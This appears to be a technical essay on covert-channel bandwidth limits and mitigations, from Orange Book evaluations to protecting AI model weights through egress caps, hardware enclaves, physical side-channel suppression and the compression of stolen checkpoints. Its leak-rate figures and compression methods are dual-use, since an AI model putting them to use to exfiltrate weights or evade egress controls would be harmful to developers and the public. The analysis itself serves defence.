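The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Information Systems, Multics MR11.0* (1986) shows which measures against covert channels evaluators accepted. Honeywell had closed some channels completely, for instance by preventing a program from detecting that a forbidden object existed. It relied on auditing for channels that used slow events, such as filling an entire disk pack, because sending much data this way would generate a huge volume of audit messages.

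A general limiter covered most of the remaining storage channels and some timing channels. The system counted every event that a process might be using as a signal, such as adding a page to a mailbox or removing one. After every 100 events, it checked how long they had taken. If they had taken less than a second, it delayed the process until its rate fell below 10 bits per second and wrote an audit message. Administrators could change both thresholds.

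Because the limiter counted all these events together, a process could not get around it by spreading its data over several channels. But the cap was 100 bits per second, a hundred times the guideline's acceptable rate for most settings. A process that caused 99 events per second would trigger neither the delay nor the limiter's audit message. At one bit per event, it could send a 256-bit encryption key in less than three seconds. The limiter kept a separate count for each process, so several cooperating senders could presumably exceed 100 bits per second together.

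Honeywell did nothing specific about timing channels through the scheduler and the paging system, which moves data between memory and disk. The evaluators described these channels as extremely noisy and quite slow. According to a Multics Technical Bulletin, H signals through the paging channel by either causing a lot of paging or not, and L reads the signal by timing its own requests for data. The bulletin also describes the channel as very noisy, but usable at a low rate when the machine is lightly loaded and the programs use an elaborate code. Class B2 required a search only for storage channels, so leaving the paging channel open did not prevent the rating.

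### Leak times for a key and a page

The three figures look very different when converted into leak times. The table assumes a noiseless channel and a page of 2,000 eight-bit characters, somewhat shorter than the page used earlier.

| Rate (bits per second) | 256-bit key | 2,000-character page |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1 | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |
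| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 44 hours |

At 1 bit per second, copying a large number of documents would be tedious, but a spy could obtain a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes. The key may also be worth more than the documents, since a spy who has already collected files or messages encrypted with it could then read them all.

A channel just below 0.1 bits per second falls under the guideline's threshold for auditing, but in a year of continuous use it could carry almost 200 pages, or about 12,000 keys.

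Gligor's guide calls the lower two figures "not justified based on any specific policy". It argues, with two examples, that a sensible limit depends on the application.

In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each of about 2.1 million bits, and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. An image leaks in about three and a half minutes, so less than 0.2 percent of the collection leaks in an hour. Leaking the whole collection would take 24 days, and an auditor would very probably notice the channel being used for that long. Gligor considers the threat negligible and would accept 10,000 bits per second or more.

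In the other case, a system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for about eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in less than 11 minutes and is exposed for most of the time it is in use. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key takes almost nine hours to leak and has already been replaced.

The two limits differ by a factor of five million, which is a strong argument against using one limit everywhere. But the satellite example depends on the images being about equally valuable. If one image shows something important and H can identify it, the spy needs only three and a half minutes.

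Gligor lists other factors that matter besides a channel's rate. A channel of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable on a machine that holds only secret and top secret data, because nothing can leak below secret, but unacceptable on one that also serves people with no clearance. Some fast channels are also hard to use. Channels through processor scheduling could reach 300 bits per second on the fast workstations of 1993. Gligor still thought spies less likely to choose them than the much slower upgraded directory channel, because spies could not control the scheduling and other programs added noise. The guide therefore recommends that developers build in adjustable delays, so that each site can set its own limit.

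### The small message criterion

A channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang made this point in 1994 with a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes one clock tick and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. It delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks.

Channels with zero capacity can pose very different risks. If a tick lasts one second, this channel delivers only 24 bits in its first year, which might reveal a short code but not a modern encryption key. The zero-capacity channel in the previous section slowed more gradually and leaked a whole key in a day and a half.

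Moskowitz and Kang's "small message criterion" defines a tolerable leak by the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to leak and the fidelity with which it arrives. A site could, for instance, rule that no 256-bit message may leak within 90 days with more than 90 percent of its bits correct. It could tighten the criterion for a system that holds especially sensitive information.

The fidelity condition needs some care, because a message with errors may still be useful. Suppose a spy receives a 256-bit key with three wrong bits and does not know which they are. A computer can quickly try all 2.8 million or so combinations of three bits against a message encrypted with the key. With 26 wrong bits, or about 10 percent, there are more than 10^35 combinations, far too many to try. Errors matter less in a document, since a person can often read a page with many wrong letters.

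The criterion suits keys and passwords, but Moskowitz and Kang proposed it as a way to state a limit and did not offer general values for the three quantities. A site still had to work out how long each of its secrets stayed sensitive.

### The cost of stricter limits

The argument for the Orange Book's limits is that lower ones would have made systems too slow to use. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a database that keeps copies of low-level records at higher levels. When a low-level user tries to update a record, every higher-level user must agree before the change takes effect. The low-level user learns only whether the update succeeded, but a higher-level user can send a 1 by voting to abort and a 0 by voting to accept.

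The system can disguise H's votes by making other users abort at random. L then sees some failures that H did not cause, but honest updates also fail more often and L has to repeat them. The table shows results from their model for 15 users, assuming for illustration that each attempt takes 10 milliseconds. The last column gives the average time for an update when nobody is signalling.

| Chance that each user aborts | Channel capacity (bits per second) | Time for an honest update |
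|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100 | 10 milliseconds |
| 5% | 33 | 22 milliseconds |
| 10% | 15 | 49 milliseconds |
| 30% | 0.5 | 2.1 seconds |

Reducing this channel's bandwidth below 1 bit per second makes legitimate updates about 200 times slower. A customer who needed the database for daily work would probably reject such a slow system, and might then buy one with no protection against covert channels.

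Random aborts are a crude defence, and better ones disrupt normal work less. The Multics limiter had almost no effect on normal work because it delayed only processes that exceeded 100 events per second. A limit of 1 event per second would have been more disruptive, because mailboxes and other shared objects grow and shrink constantly in ordinary use. Millen doubted the claim that channels were too expensive to remove. Proctor and Neumann had proposed a system for sharing data between levels with no covert channels, and he suspected that it was never built because no sponsor wanted to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done".

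Hardware has since made the figures harder to meet. Millen pointed out in 1999 that channels through shared hardware, such as the memory bus, carried thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable. For machines that share hardware this way, 1 bit per second had become a goal that developers usually could not meet.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The Defense Department cancelled the Orange Book in 2002. By then, evaluations had moved to the Common Criteria, an international standard that grades the depth of an evaluation from EAL1 to EAL7. Version 2.3 required a covert channel analysis at EAL5 and above. Developers had to look for channels and estimate their capacities, but the standard set no maximum.

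The XTS-400, a label-enforcing system made by BAE Systems, went through an evaluation at this level. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report BAE Systems Information Technology, Inc. XTS-400 Version 6.4.U4* (2008), the system enforced Bell-LaPadula rules with 16 ranks and 64 categories, the minimum numbers the Orange Book suggested. A commercial laboratory did most of the evaluation. The National Security Agency documented the vulnerability analysis, which under version 2.3 included covert channels, in a proprietary report, so a buyer could learn that the system had passed without seeing that analysis.

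Later versions of the Common Criteria dropped the separate covert channel analysis and left the subject to the general search for vulnerabilities. The standard also has an optional requirement that a product limit "illicit information flows" to a maximum capacity, but whoever writes the product's security requirements sets the figure.

### The current US rule, SC-31

The main US government rule on covert channels today is SC-31, a control in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures for federal systems. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the Revision 5 text. An organisation that adopts the control must identify where communications within its system could provide covert storage or timing channels, and estimate their maximum bandwidth.

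NIST adds three optional enhancements, which Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists:

- SC-31(1) calls for testing some of the channels to find out which ones are exploitable.
- SC-31(2) calls for reducing the maximum bandwidth of the channels to "organization-defined values".
- SC-31(3) calls for measuring the bandwidth of some of the channels in, as Aerospace Corporation's *SC-31(3)* words it, the system's "operational environment".

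An operational measurement will often be lower than the idle-machine maximum that Gligor recommended. An organisation that uses both SC-31(2) and SC-31(3) should therefore specify whether its limit applies to the idle-machine maximum or the operational measurement. Otherwise a channel could meet the limit when measured on a busy machine but exceed it when the machine is idle.

The reason for tolerating some leakage has hardly changed since 1985. In its discussion of the bandwidth enhancement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, NIST states that completely eliminating covert channels, especially timing channels, usually affects performance significantly.

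SC-31 is not in any of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. A federal agency can therefore implement the whole high baseline without looking for covert channels. NIST recommends covert channel analysis mainly where information might cross between security domains, as in multilevel systems, systems that pass data between networks of different classifications, and systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks.

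The Orange Book's three figures are no longer binding, and neither the Common Criteria nor SC-31 has replaced them. An organisation that adopts SC-31(2) must choose its own limit, and either 0.002 or 10,000 bits per second would satisfy the control's wording.

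## Closing, slowing and auditing covert channels

An organisation can meet its chosen bandwidth limit by closing the channel or slowing it. Removing the resource that the high program (H) and the low program (L) share closes the channel, while adding a delay that they cannot avoid limits its rate. The organisation can also leave the channel open and watch for its use. Noise may only make the channel harder to use, so the organisation cannot rely on it to meet the limit unless someone has calculated how much information still gets through.

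### Dividing resources by label

If each label has its own fixed share of a disk or table, H's activity doesn't affect whether L's requests succeed. The drawback is that one label may run short while another's share sits unused. Some resources can be separated by label with little loss of speed. Gligor gives the example of the names that UNIX programs use to find one another's message queues.

A system cannot divide a memory bus this way, but it can divide the time on the bus among programs. On a machine with several processors, the scheduler can let programs run simultaneously only if they have the same label. L then competes for the bus only with programs at its own level. In the worst case, every waiting program has a different label, so only one processor can work at a time. On an eight-processor machine, that leaves seven-eighths of the computing power unused.

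Proctor and Neumann describe two ways to waste fewer resources. One, "delayed allocation", gives programs at the lowest label first claim on a resource and lets programs at higher labels borrow what is left. The system takes a borrowed resource back when a low program requests it. To hide the borrowing, the system must make every low request take as long as the slowest case, even when the resource is free. Busy low programs can also keep high ones from getting the resource at all.

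Under "manual allocation", each label's share of a resource changes only in response to something a Trojan horse cannot fake, such as a person logging in over a direct connection to the TCB. For example, a system could divide processor time among labels in proportion to the number of people working at each one, provided that number is not secret.

### A separate processor for each label

Proctor and Neumann doubted that these strategies could make a general-purpose processor safe to share. Designers would have to apply them to processor time, memory, the bus, and the kernel's running time and internal storage. The lowest layers of the kernel seemed bound to allocate some of these resources according to current demand. Allocating fixed shares of every resource might work, but the machine would then be little more efficient than several smaller ones.

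Their 1992 design therefore uses the smaller machines. Each processor handles one label, and the labels share only simple devices such as network lines, printers and some disks. These devices run so little software that a designer has a realistic chance of accounting for every shared resource.

The shared disk follows a fixed schedule in which each period belongs first to one label, then passes to higher labels when that one has no more requests. The disk arm must reach a set position before the period ends, so its location does not reveal to the next label what the previous one was reading. High machines use this disk to fetch copies of low files, while everyday work stays on ordinary disks that each hold data at a single label.

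Copies of low files reach the high machines late. The system also cannot fully automate releasing data to a lower label, confirming that data sent upward has arrived, or matching records at different levels, so people have to do part of this work. A site with hundreds of labels could not afford a processor for each. Proctor and Neumann suggest grouping labels that exactly the same users may read, because a leak within such a group reaches nobody who lacks clearance. This helps only if the users have few different clearances.

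They thought these drawbacks acceptable because they rejected most arguments for tolerating slow leaks. They doubted that many security officers worry about how quickly data leaks rather than whether it leaks. They would tolerate a slow channel if the secret would expire before it got out, or if the data was worth too little for an attacker to bother. They also called it a fallacy to assume that a channel too hard for developers to remove must be too hard for a spy to use.

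Moskowitz and Kang took the opposite view, that practical systems will always have some covert channels. In their example, a low payroll program has a high program calculate an employee's pay from a low record of hours worked, and then resets the hours to zero. If the high program confirms that it has finished, it can signal through the timing of the reply. If it sends no reply, the low program may erase hours that the high program has not read. Keeping old versions of the record helps, but the system must eventually delete them and may do so too soon.

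The disagreement is largely about what customers can do without. Proctor and Neumann were willing to give up automatic confirmation, while Moskowitz and Kang treated it as a requirement. Cheaper processors have since strengthened the case for separate machines, although GPU servers are still expensive enough that leaving one idle wastes considerable money.

### Time protection: sharing one processor in turns

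Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, tried to make a shared processor safe after all. They built a set of mechanisms into the seL4 microkernel to stop programs from signalling through the state they leave in the hardware, and tested them on Arm and x86 processors. The kernel groups programs into domains, which can correspond to labels, and the domains take turns. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) sets out the steps:

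1. **Partition the shared caches.** The memory address of a piece of data determines where in a large cache it can go. The kernel gives each domain memory that maps to a different part of the cache, a technique known as cache colouring, so H cannot push out L's data.
2. **Copy the kernel.** Even code that programs only read can carry a signal, because L can detect whether H has recently brought it into the cache. Each domain therefore gets its own copy of the kernel in its own part of memory.
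3. **Flush the rest.** The domains use the small caches and other state inside a core one after another. The kernel resets this state when it switches domains, but not when it switches between programs in the same domain.
4. **Pad the switch.** A flush takes longer if H has left more changed data to write back, so its length could itself be a signal. The next domain therefore starts no earlier than the end of the previous domain's turn plus a fixed padding time, which must cover the slowest possible flush.
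5. **Partition the interrupts.** H could arrange for a device to interrupt the processor during L's turn, and L would notice the pause. The kernel blocks interrupts that belong to other domains, apart from the timer that ends each turn.

The padding can also close a channel that Murray and colleagues knew about, in which one partition delays the next by making a request just before its turn ends. The system's designer sets the padding time and must allow for such requests.

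If every step works, H's activity leaves nothing in the processor's stored state for L to measure, however long L keeps trying. This is a much stronger guarantee than noise provides, but it slows the system because each domain gets only part of the cache and the processor does no useful work during the padding.

The guarantee also depends on the hardware. A conventional processor specification describes the results of instructions, but not all the hidden state that affects their speed. Time protection needs a fuller specification that lets the kernel partition or reset every piece of state through which one domain could affect another's timing. The designer must also know how long a reset can take. Overlooking a single piece of shared state can leave a channel open, as happened with the access counters shared by NVIDIA's GPU partitions.

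Time protection does not stop domains that run simultaneously from competing for the memory bus, because bus contention is not stored state that a kernel can flush. Preventing this requires hardware that divides the bus between domains, or a scheduler that runs domains of only one label at a time.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalised the mechanisms and the hardware they rely on in a form that can be linked to seL4's existing proofs about storage channels. Sison was still working towards such a proof for seL4 itself in 2026.

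### Delays and random identifiers

Developers usually add delays only to channels that work by exhausting a resource. Legitimate programs rarely exhaust a resource, such as by filling a table, so a delay on the resulting error message hardly affects them. Gligor warns that the delay must cover every route to the channel. For one UNIX variable, the guide lists nine routes through five operations, such as opening, creating and deleting a file. Putting the delay in the internal functions these routes share covers them all, but the delay must then be long enough for the fastest route, so slower operations wait longer than necessary.

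A delay that covers every route gives a calculable limit, provided that the calculation lets H favour whichever symbol is faster to send.

Delays are a poor remedy for channels that use counters, because programs use counters all the time. Assigning numbers in an unpredictable order works better. Gligor puts the bandwidth of the channel through UNIX process numbers at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems, and says random numbering can make it negligible with almost no overhead. Random numbering works less well when few numbers are available.

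### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

L needs a clock to read a timing channel, so a system can slow all such channels at once by making its clocks less precise. Hu described this approach, called fuzzy time, in 1991. It was part of the VAX security kernel, the hypervisor that Digital Equipment Corporation designed for the Orange Book's A1 class.

The kernel intercepts every event that a program could use to tell the time, including timer signals and notices that a disk operation has finished. It holds these events until the next tick of a clock that ticks at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The system time that programs can read also changes only on these ticks, and the kernel rounds it to a tenth of a second.

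Fuzzy time mainly targeted the memory bus. Without it, H could send more than 1,000 bits per second over the bus. With it, L gets only about 50 readings per second, and H does not know when L takes them because each processor has its own random clock. In tests on the real system, the channel's rate fell below 10 bits per second, and fuzzy time used only 5 to 6 percent of the processor's capacity.

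Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, pointed out that this result shows only how fast one sender and receiver written by Hu's colleagues ran, not the channel's limit. Hu believed calculating the capacity was intractable, and Gray tried and failed to do it. If H makes one binary choice per millisecond, there are 2^100 possible signals in a tenth of a second, and the calculation has to find the best way of choosing among them. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, used a model with the same average tick and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, five times the figure from the tests. Trostle suggested further changes, including a redesigned scheduler, to close or reduce the channel.

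Gray also thought the method had drawbacks beyond the small loss of processor capacity. Every disk request waits for a tick before it goes out, and the reply waits for another before it comes back. This probably slows databases noticeably, but nobody had measured it. Programs that control machinery may need a more accurate clock than the method allows. The method also uses so many random numbers that the VAX designers settled for lower-quality ones, and an attacker who could predict them would recover much of the lost timing information.

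*Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) applies the idea to a modern hypervisor. The x86 processors it runs on give programs a cycle counter, which the hypervisor would also have to blur. That may not be enough if L can run on two cores and use one as a clock by counting steps.

### Sharing the bus only some of the time

Gray proposed probabilistic partitioning, a remedy that puts a calculable limit on the channel's bandwidth. Every 10 milliseconds, the hardware randomly chooses between open mode, in which the processors compete for the bus as usual, and divided mode, in which each processor gets fixed turns and H cannot affect L.

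The table applies Gray's model to a machine with four processors. It assumes that H can send 100 distinguishable signals and that a single processor can use the whole bus in open mode.

| Share of time in open mode | Capacity (bits per second) | Most of the bus one processor can use, on average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 664 | 100% |
| 50% | 331 | 63% |
| 10% | 66 | 33% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 26% |
| 0% | 0 | 25% |

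With probabilistic partitioning, the bus could be undivided only about 0.15 percent of the time to meet the Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second. Dividing it permanently would close the channel and perform almost as well, so probabilistic partitioning is more useful for looser limits. It also needs special hardware and affects only the bus, whereas fuzzy time slows every timing channel.

### The Pump

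Some covert channels are part of a service that users want to keep, such as acknowledgements for data sent from a low machine to a high one. The slides for *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems* explain that the simplest safe design is an optical fibre that carries data in one direction only. With this design, the sender never learns whether a message got through. If the system allows acknowledgements, the high machine can signal to the low one by varying when it sends them.

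In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) of the Naval Research Laboratory proposed a compromise. Their Pump is a trusted device between the two machines. It stores each message from L in a buffer and sends L an acknowledgement. Separately, it passes the message to H and deletes its copy once H confirms receipt.

A buffer alone is not enough, because H can stop accepting messages until the buffer fills up. L then gets an acknowledgement only when H makes room, and H can choose that moment precisely. Kang and Moskowitz calculate that this channel can carry up to one bit in the minimum time an acknowledgement takes. If that time is 1 millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits per second.

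The Pump therefore adds a random delay to each acknowledgement and adjusts the average delay so that L's waiting time matches the average of H's recent response times. This does little to slow an honest sender, since it cannot keep sending faster than the receiver accepts messages anyway. For a Trojan horse to fill the buffer, H has to slow down, but this raises H's average response time, so L's acknowledgements slow down too and the buffer takes longer to fill.

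The random delays also have no fixed maximum related to their average. If they never exceeded 10 milliseconds, any longer wait would have to come from H, so H could use longer waits to send signals without error.

Kang and Moskowitz give the Pump's worst-case capacity as

C = 1 / (n × O)

where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold and O is the minimum acknowledgement time. This assumes that the Pump averages over at least n of H's responses. With O at 1 millisecond, a buffer of 100 messages limits the leak to 10 bits per second, and a buffer of 1,000 limits it to 1.

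They derived this bound from three strategies that H and L might use, but did not prove that no better strategy exists. They judged the bound to be valid for the third strategy, in which H signals by shifting the average itself, without fully analyzing it. The slides on one-way communication call the Pump "very hard to analyze". The bound is still better evidence than the fuzzy-time tests because it comes from reasoning about the best an attacker could do with each strategy, but a cautious user would leave some margin.

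### Predicting when outputs will appear

In 2010, Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed predictive mitigation, a way to limit the total leak. A trusted component holds H's outputs and releases them on a schedule fixed in advance. As long as an output is ready at each scheduled time, L learns nothing from the timing. If none is ready, the prediction has failed, L learns something from the failure, and the component switches to a slower schedule.

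In a simple version, the first schedule releases an output every millisecond and each failure doubles the interval. Let T be the running time in milliseconds. The first failure can come no earlier than 1 millisecond, the second no earlier than 3, the third no earlier than 7, and so on, so there are at most log2(T + 1) failures. Each one happens at one of at most T moments or not at all, which gives L no more than log2(T + 1) bits. The total leak is therefore at most

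(log2(T + 1))² bits

| Running time | Maximum total leak (bits) |
|---|---:|
| 1 second | 99 |
| 1 hour | 474 |
| 1 day | 695 |
| 1 year | 1,216 |

The bound holds whatever H does and does not depend on noise. H's long-run capacity is zero, but the bound does not rule out the leak of a 512-bit key within a day, so a site with short secrets would still need a small message criterion.

An honest program with irregular output may have to wait a long time. After 20 failures, the simple version releases one output every 17 minutes. Askarov and colleagues describe a wider class of schedules that trade leakage against speed. The bound covers only the timing of outputs that pass through the component, not their contents, and it does not help if L runs on the same machine and can time the cache directly.

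### What an audit log can show

Auditing leaves the channel open and relies on the fear of discovery to deter its use. An auditor must be able to identify the sender and receiver from the log without accusing too many honest users. After finding a leak, the auditor can also use the log to help estimate the leak's rate, and so how much data could have escaped. The log usually cannot show what escaped, because the sender can encrypt the data first. Gligor says that only an unbroken run of 0s or 1s is clearly not a message.

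Most audit records list the program, the object, their labels, the operation and whether it succeeded, but not the internal variable that carried the signal. An error such as "table full" may reveal which variable L was testing, but a successful request is ambiguous because the same operation can send a bit, read a bit or do ordinary work, depending on the state of the system. Adding the variable to each record helps only partly, since many operations involve several variables.

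Spies can exploit this ambiguity. In the file-creation checks that Shieh described, for example, an error at the second check also reveals that the first resource was available. H and L can use such inferences to spread a message over several channels so that each one appears to carry only a constant string of 0s or 1s. An auditor who examined each channel separately would dismiss them all as noise.

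Timing channels are even harder to audit. H signals on the memory bus through ordinary memory accesses, which the TCB does not handle one by one, so there is no practical event to log. Auditing may also push spies towards the channels it covers worst. Gligor says they may prefer a noisy channel through identifiers to the error-free upgraded directory, because an auditor is less likely to recognise that the noisy channel is being used.

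Even a perfect log can only limit how long a leak continues before someone stops it, not the rate of the leak. If an administrator reviews the log once a day, a channel of 1 bit per second can carry 86,400 bits between reviews, enough for 168 keys of 512 bits. The Orange Book's advice to audit channels above 0.1 bits per second therefore does little to protect keys unless the system raises an alarm within minutes.

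## How long a model checkpoint takes to leak through a slow channel

A channel of 1 bit per second can leak an encryption key in minutes, but would need about 250,000 years to leak a one-terabyte checkpoint. Some recent plans for protecting AI models depend on this difference. They accept that an attacker may get some data out, and try to keep the rate low enough that the model is obsolete before the attacker has a complete copy.

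### Size divided by rate

The time to leak a file is its size in bits divided by the channel's rate. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8 million seconds, or 93 days. The times in the table are for a channel that runs without errors or interruptions and an attacker who does not compress the file.

| Rate (bits per second) | Example | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---:|---|---:|
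| 1 | Acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book | 250,000 years |
| 100 | "High" bandwidth in the Orange Book | 2,500 years |
| 8,500 | Access counters, between partitions of a GH200 | 30 years |
| 60,710 | NVLink on a DGX-1 | 4.2 years |
| 362,000 | Shared cache on Amazon EC2 | 256 days |
| 1,000,000 | | 93 days |
| 24,000,000 | On-chip network of a V100 | 3.9 days |
| 1,000,000,000 | Ordinary office network cable | 2.2 hours |

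An organisation that only has checkpoints to protect could ignore the full-table and upgraded-directory channels that evaluators studied in the 1980s, but not the channels in shared hardware, some of which would leak the whole file in days. These channels only carry data from H to L on the same machine, so L still has to get the file out of the building.

A defender can also use how long the weights stay valuable to calculate the leak rate to stay below. Assuming they lose their value in two years, or about 63 million seconds, leaking the whole terabyte in that time would take a rate of 8 trillion bits / 63 million seconds, or about 127 kilobits per second. If rivals catch up in six months, the threshold rises to 507 kilobits per second, and if the weights stay dangerous for five years, it falls to 51 kilobits per second.

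The threshold also grows with the model's size. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 as having 671 billion parameters (weights). At two bytes each, they take up 1.34 terabytes, which would leak in two years at 170 kilobits per second. Some newer models are larger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to "multi-terabyte model weights", and a reader commenting on Rinberg's blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) cites Elon Musk for a figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would leak in two years at about 760 kilobits per second.

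### Egress limits at Anthropic

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected environment in a given time. In a 2024 Redwood Research blog post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed using one to protect model weights and argued that a limit on total uploads might keep the weights in even if an attacker had full control of the servers that run the model. The limit would also be relatively simple to enforce, because the device that counts the bits does not need to interpret them.

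In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. The controls are meant to slow the theft of model weights, so that an attacker who tries to go faster produces unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The company also found that setting limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

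The February 2026 risk report still described the limits as making theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which is a more modest aim than preventing it. Anthropic also wrote that its protections at this level did not cover state attackers with novel techniques, or insiders with persistent access to the systems that process the weights.

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a later company-wide security effort that began in April included setting Anthropic's computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. With that default, a rate limit only has to cover the connections that someone has deliberately opened.

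Anthropic's announcements do not say what the limit is, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the controls would delay a leak. A three-terabyte model would take under seven hours to leak at 1 gigabit per second and about four weeks at 10 megabits per second.

### Hardware caps in the SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want the cap to hold even if nobody detects the theft. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the RAND Corporation's term for security that could plausibly stop the most capable state attackers. The draft standard assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Relying on noticing unusual traffic is risky against such an opponent.

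The standard places every system that directly handles the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. In label terms, the enclave is high and the network around it is low. Hardware at the boundary limits the rate of outgoing data, so even an attacker who controls all the software inside cannot exceed the limit. Anything too large to send at that rate has to leave on encrypted physical media.

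Developers sometimes train one model across several sites, which normally requires the sites to exchange large updates continually. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under the cap. They suggest, speculatively, that sites could instead synchronise once a day by carrying drives between them.

The standard gives no number for the cap and lists the specific thresholds among its open questions. Under the standard, organisations should choose a cap based on the model's size and the threat, so that theft would take unacceptably long. The standard's stated assumption is that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the organisation needs other controls.

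### Physical channels and a limit of kilobits per second

Capping the bandwidth of a network cable does not limit data that leaves by radio or through the floor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, surveys these physical routes in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The survey includes rates measured in earlier experiments, and the last column below shows how long a one-terabyte checkpoint would take to leak at each rate.

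| Route | Needs a purpose-built transmitter | Measured rate (bits per second) | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vibration through 63.5 mm of steel | Yes | 17,370,000 | 5.3 days |
| Ultrasound through 0.7 m of air | Yes | 800,000 | 116 days |
| Radio emissions from ordinary memory chips, at point-blank range | No | 300,000 | 309 days |
| The same emissions through 15 cm of concrete | No | 100,000 | 2.5 years |
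| Power line, by varying the processor's load | No | 1,000 | 250 years |
| Magnetic field through a metal enclosure, 1.5 m away | No | 40 | 6,300 years |

The survey proposes to tolerate a few kilobits per second instead of trying to stop every leak. The reasoning rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a channel with random noise as

C = B × log2(1 + S/N)

B is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. A defender can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters and raise the noise with jammers. Limiting a 1-gigahertz radio band to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The formula's limit applies to any code the attacker might use, as long as the attacker cannot predict the noise, whereas the fuzzy-time tests measured one sender and receiver.

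MIRI estimates that the equipment for a unit of eight server racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. Closing every channel completely would cost far more. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and the survey recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone relies on the design.

MIRI was considering how countries could verify a treaty on AI, so the survey's limit does not transfer directly to protecting secrets. Under such a treaty, the suspected cheat is the data centre's owner, and inspectors want to prevent hidden communication that would support secret training or use of a model. A few kilobits per second is too slow for ordinary training across machines. The inspectors also need to catch only one violation, whereas a company protecting its weights has to catch every theft.

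The survey calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than three years to leak at 5 kilobits per second. A one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 50 years at the same rate, which seems to leave a wide margin.

### Compressing the weights before they leave

An attacker can compress the checkpoint before sending it. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but a model that serves users must work as soon as it is loaded. A thief can compress the file further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tests how much smaller this makes the file.

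Their method divides the weights into small groups and uses a clustering algorithm to build a short list of typical groups. The compressed file stores which entry on the list is closest to each group, and further rounds encode part of the remaining error. The decompressed weights are only approximate, so the researchers briefly train the model again on public text.

They applied this to two open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. They also compressed Llama-3-70B but did not fully test it. The last column below shows the channel rate needed to leak a checkpoint of 500 billion weights in two years if it compressed equally well.

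| Bits per weight | Model | Score after repair | Original score | Two-year rate (bits per second) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | Uncompressed | – | – | 127,000 |
| 3.01 | Qwen2-7B | 65.5% | 70.5% | 23,800 |
| 2.26 | Qwen2-7B | 61.2% | 70.5% | 17,900 |
| 1.5 | Qwen2-7B | 48.5% | 70.5% | 11,900 |
| 2.03 | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.5% | 56.5% | 16,100 |
| 1.15 | Qwen2-1.5B | 54.9% | 56.5% | 9,100 |
| 0.58 | Qwen2-1.5B | 48.4% | 56.5% | 4,600 |
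| 0.1 | Llama-3-70B | – | – | 800 |

Brown and colleagues describe compression to 1.15 bits per weight as 16-fold, a figure Brown and Mazeika had already reported in 2024 in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. If the company's own file already uses 8 bits per weight, the reduction is only about sevenfold.

The smaller model lost 1.6 percentage points at this level, but the larger one lost 22 at 1.5 bits. One likely reason is that the researchers repaired the smaller model with 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text and the larger one with only 50 million. They did not test whether repairing the larger model with more text would have closed the gap.

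Repairing a model costs far less than training one from scratch. Qwen2's developers trained it on 7 trillion tokens, so a repair that uses 1 billion tokens needs about one seven-thousandth as many. The cost of training a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a thief would pay a similarly small fraction of the original training cost. Nobody has shown that the fraction stays this small for a frontier model, and an exam score does not measure whether the repaired model can still do long and difficult tasks.

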